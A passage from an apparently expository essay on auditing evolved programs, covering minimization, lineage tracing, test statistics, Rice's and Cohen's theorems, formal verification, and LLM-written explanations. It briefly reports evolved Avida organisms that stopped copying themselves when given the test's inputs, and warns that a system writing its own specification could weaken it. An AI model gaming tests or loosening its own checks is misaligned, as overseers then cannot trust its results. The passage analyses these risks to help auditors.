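In the four-instruction example, minimization would remove one of the two instructions that set X to 0 and keep the other, which is then essential. The shorter program still works and is often easier to understand than a list of knockouts. Minimization also takes far fewer tests than knocking out every pair. But which instruction survives depends on the order of removal, so two auditors can end up with different programs. Each program shows a way of doing the job, but not that the original had a backup.

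Small losses can also add up. Thompson found that his tests could not detect the effect of clamping some of the cells in one corner, but clamping all of them had a noticeable effect. He had to finish by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. Suppose a test can detect a 1 percent drop in performance, and each removal causes a 0.5 percent drop. If the auditor compares each version only with the one before it, ten removals pass and performance falls by about 5 percent. Comparing each version with the original program would catch the loss at the second or third removal.

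A more serious problem is that minimization removes anything the tests do not use. If a program does something harmful only when it receives a certain number, and the tests do not include that number, minimization removes the harmful code as if it were dead code. This helps someone who plans to run the shorter program instead of the original, but the shorter program misleads anyone who wants to know what the original might do, because the most important part is missing.

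### Lineage tracing

If a simulator has saved every ancestor of a program, an auditor can look for when a behavior first appeared. In a line of 1,000 ancestors, the auditor tests the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, and finds the change in about ten tests. If the behavior came and went several times, this method finds only one of the changes.

An evolved behavior can be easier to understand when it first appears than after further evolution. Thompson and Layzell went back to the first circuit in their evolutionary run that responded to frequency. After a high input ended, the circuit's output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the input had lasted. The final circuit had a similar internal oscillation, but its output was steady, so the mechanism was much harder to see.

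They also compared this early circuit with its immediate predecessor, which could not distinguish the tones. The two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input it did not use. Because the circuit's loops had not changed, this was evidence against one possible explanation, that pulses were circulating around them.

Auditors can also compare a program with its relatives still in the population. If several slightly different programs all perform a task, the parts that differ are probably not essential, though the parts they share may be there only because they were inherited from a common ancestor.

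All of this depends on good records of a program's lineage. Avida keeps these records, and the tracer tokens in the Google soup similarly track single bytes, but an auditor who receives only the finished program can't trace its lineage.

### What passing tests establishes

An auditor can also treat the program as a closed box and check its outputs against a specification, which is a statement of what it should do. Suppose that the program fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

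(1 − p)^n

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. So after a million passes in a row, we can be 95 percent confident that the program fails on no more than about 3 inputs in a million. That may not be good enough, because a program that runs a billion times a day could fail 3,000 times a day at that rate.

The figure applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a program misbehaves when it reads one particular 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so a million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of including it. A 95 percent chance of finding the fault would require about 13 billion tests. If the program misbehaves only on a particular combination of two such numbers, a computer running a million tests per second would need about 1.75 million years to have the same chance. Yet the input that triggers the fault might come up every day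 in use, because it is a common setting or because an attacker supplies it. Selection can produce programs of this kind. Ofria's Avida organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's numbers.

An auditor also needs tests that had no part in choosing the program. An evolutionary search might try a million programs, each of which gives the wrong answer half the time, and keep any that pass 20 tests. Each program's chance of passing by luck is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million, so the search will probably find one or two that pass. Those 20 passes are no evidence of how a program will do on the next 20 inputs.

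Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a pass. This is easy for EQU, where every bit is either right or wrong. But GenProg's incorrect patches passed because the tests were too weak, and even self-replication is hard to define. Knierim and colleagues call their threshold for a self-replicator "somewhat arbitrary".

Testing can prove a program correct when it covers every case, as it did for Langdon's multiplexer programs. Fewer tests can be enough if the auditor knows something about the program's structure. The formula discussed earlier matched x² + x + 1 at all 21 test values but was badly wrong elsewhere. If an auditor can see that a formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and never multiplies more than 21 copies of x together, then its difference from the right formula is either zero everywhere or zero for at most 21 values of x. Exact matches at 22 different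 values therefore prove that the two formulas agree everywhere. One more test, at a new value, would have exposed the bad formula.

### Two results about what no checker can do

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what programs compute. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program has it. People sometimes say that mathematics rules out a reliable audit of software, usually with this theorem in mind.

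No method can tell, for every program, whether it will output the number 1, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever finish. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, ignores its output and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 only if Q finishes, so we could use the method to tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

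In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved a similar result about computer viruses. Given any virus detector, a programmer can write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the detector classifies it as safe and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

Both results are about methods that must give the right answer for every program. They do not rule out proofs about particular programs, and they do not apply to a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know". An operator could refuse to run any program that the checker cannot prove safe. This would reject some harmless programs, including Cohen's if it did nothing, but would let no dangerous ones through as long as the proofs were sound.

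Rice's theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. Programs in the Google soup run for a limited number of steps on a 128-byte tape, so anyone can find out what one of them does to a given partner by running the pair. Testing it against every possible partner would take about 10¹⁵⁴ runs. The obstacle for such programs is the amount of work, and a proof that uses a program's structure can sometimes avoid most of it.

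### Proofs about evolved programs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every allowed input. Researchers have begun to combine it with evolution. *AutoICE* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to evolve C code meant to be verifiable. *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026) deals with software for networked medical devices, where a rare fault could hurt someone. It describes reliability and satisfying constraints as central challenges for evolution with language models.

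Using a verifier during evolution has an advantage over auditing a finished program, because most evolved programs were never selected to be easy to prove correct. If the system keeps only programs that pass the verifier, it will favor structures the verifier can handle, and each surviving program will come with a proof.

However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a verifier can prove that GenProg's empty-list "repair" meets it for all inputs. Proof covers the cases that tests miss, but a program can still exploit requirements that nobody wrote down. If the same system writes both the program and the specification, it could also succeed by weakening the specification, so a person should at least read and approve the specification.

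A proof also relies on an accurate description of the machine. Thompson and Layzell's logic diagram of the evolved circuit was correct but left out the physical effect that the circuit used to measure time, so a proof based on the diagram could not have explained the timing. For a program on a virtual machine, the equivalent risk is a flaw in the simulator or the compiler.

### Explanations written by language models

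Another recent approach is to have a language model explain evolved code in ordinary language. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) does this for rules that decide which job a factory should do next and on which machine. Each rule is a formula that combines quantities such as the length of the queue and the importance of the job. The language model is used only before and after the evolution. It first analyzes successful rules and writes new ones for evolution to start from, then explains the results in a report.

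One of the published explanations, written by ChatGPT 4.0, shows why such reports need checking. It says that the formula MWT − W favors jobs on machines that have been idle for longer. MWT is the machine's waiting time, but W is the importance of the job, which the explanation leaves out. It also says that the rules often use W to give priority to critical jobs, and quotes a long formula as an example. W appears eight times in that formula, but two of those appearances are in the expression

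min(NPT, W) × (NIQ − NIQ)

which is always zero, because NIQ − NIQ is zero. This is the same kind of intron that fills Langdon's programs.

These mistakes are small, and W can still affect the result through its other appearances. But they are the kind of mistake to expect from an explanation based on the names in a formula instead of what it computes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may introduce inaccuracies. ChatGPT 4.0 is also an old model in 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

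An auditor can check an explanation of a rule by testing a prediction that follows from it. If a rule gives priority to important jobs, for example, then raising a job's importance in a simulated factory should move it forward in the queue. It is better to explain a rule's simplified form than the original, because the simplified form has fewer irrelevant names. Xu and colleagues' method may make the rules harder to read, since they note that their language model often writes longer and more complex rules than the random ones evolution would otherwise start from.

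### Is evolved code harder to audit than human code?

Engineers divide a large system into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and then design each part separately. This reduces the number of interactions an auditor has to test. Suppose a program of 1,000 instructions consists of 20 modules of 50 instructions, and the modules interact only in known ways. Testing every pair of instructions within each module takes 24,500 tests, about a twentieth of the 499,500 needed if any two instructions might interact. Evolution need not produce such divisions unless the experimenter imposes them.

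Adami made a similar point in a 1998 talk, which Lundh, in *In search of an evolutionary coding style*, recalls from memory. Adami said that code evolved in Avida eventually becomes almost unreadable because it uses everything more than once, and he compared it to the work of a madman. Lundh tried to measure the difference. He took one evolved Avida program and compared it with two imitations of human code for the same tasks, using Halstead's measures, which estimate how hard a program is to understand by counting its symbols. One of these is

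difficulty = (different operators ÷ 2) × (total operands ÷ different operands)

where operators are the instructions and operands are the things they act on. The evolved program had 19 different operators and used 3 different operands a total of 31 times, which gives a difficulty of about 98. On these measures, the two imitations were more like each other than like the evolved program.

This is very weak evidence. Lundh says that one program and two imitations cannot support a statistical conclusion, and he estimated the symbol counts for the human versions without writing the programs. The formula is also a poor fit for Avida, whose organisms have only three registers, so a program written there by a person would probably score high too.

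*A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012) made a much larger comparison, using people instead of formulas. More than 150 participants read short pieces of C code containing patches, some written by people and some generated by machine, including patches that GenProg had evolved. They answered questions about what the code did, such as which conditions would cause a certain line to run, and did slightly worse with machine-generated patches than with human ones. When the researchers added automatically written documentation to the machine-generated patches, participants were as accurate as with human patches and needed less effort. The claim in the discussion of GenProg that its patches are as easy to maintain as human ones comes from this study and depends on the added documentation.

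An algorithm generated the documentation by comparing the program before and after the patch and stating exactly what had changed, in the form "When calling A(), if X, do Y instead of Z". The documentation described what the patch did and included no guess about why, so it was much less likely to be false than the comments that language models write.

The objection that readers may not notice a wrong patch applies to one of the study's examples. The bug made PHP treat "abc" and "abcde" as equal in certain comparisons. GenProg's patch changed a different function, which trims unwanted characters from the end of a text. Judging by the published code, the patched function always removes one character, even if there is nothing to trim. Fry and colleagues treated the patch as correct because it passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others. With the added documentation, participants answered questions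 about the patched code more accurately than about the original.

The study also covers only small changes to programs that people wrote. Most available comparisons of whole programs are between genetic programming and language models. *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) found that genetic programming solved about as many standard problems as GitHub Copilot, an assistant based on a language model, but that its code was "often bloated and difficult to understand". *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) likewise reports that Copilot produced more user-friendly programs in earlier comparisons. Bloat makes it hard to compare programs of equal size, though. If 99 percent of an evolved program does nothing and an auditor can safely remove it, the remaining 1 percent may be easier to check than a human-written program of the original length.

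*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) scored the readability of code written by language models and by humans for the same tasks, and found the two generally comparable. On one set of real-world tasks, the models' code scored higher than the human version between 51 and 65 percent of the time. This suggests that programs evolved with language models could be much easier to read than those from Avida or traditional genetic programming. But the code in the study had not gone through many rounds of selection, and a readability score does not show whether a reader would find a fault.
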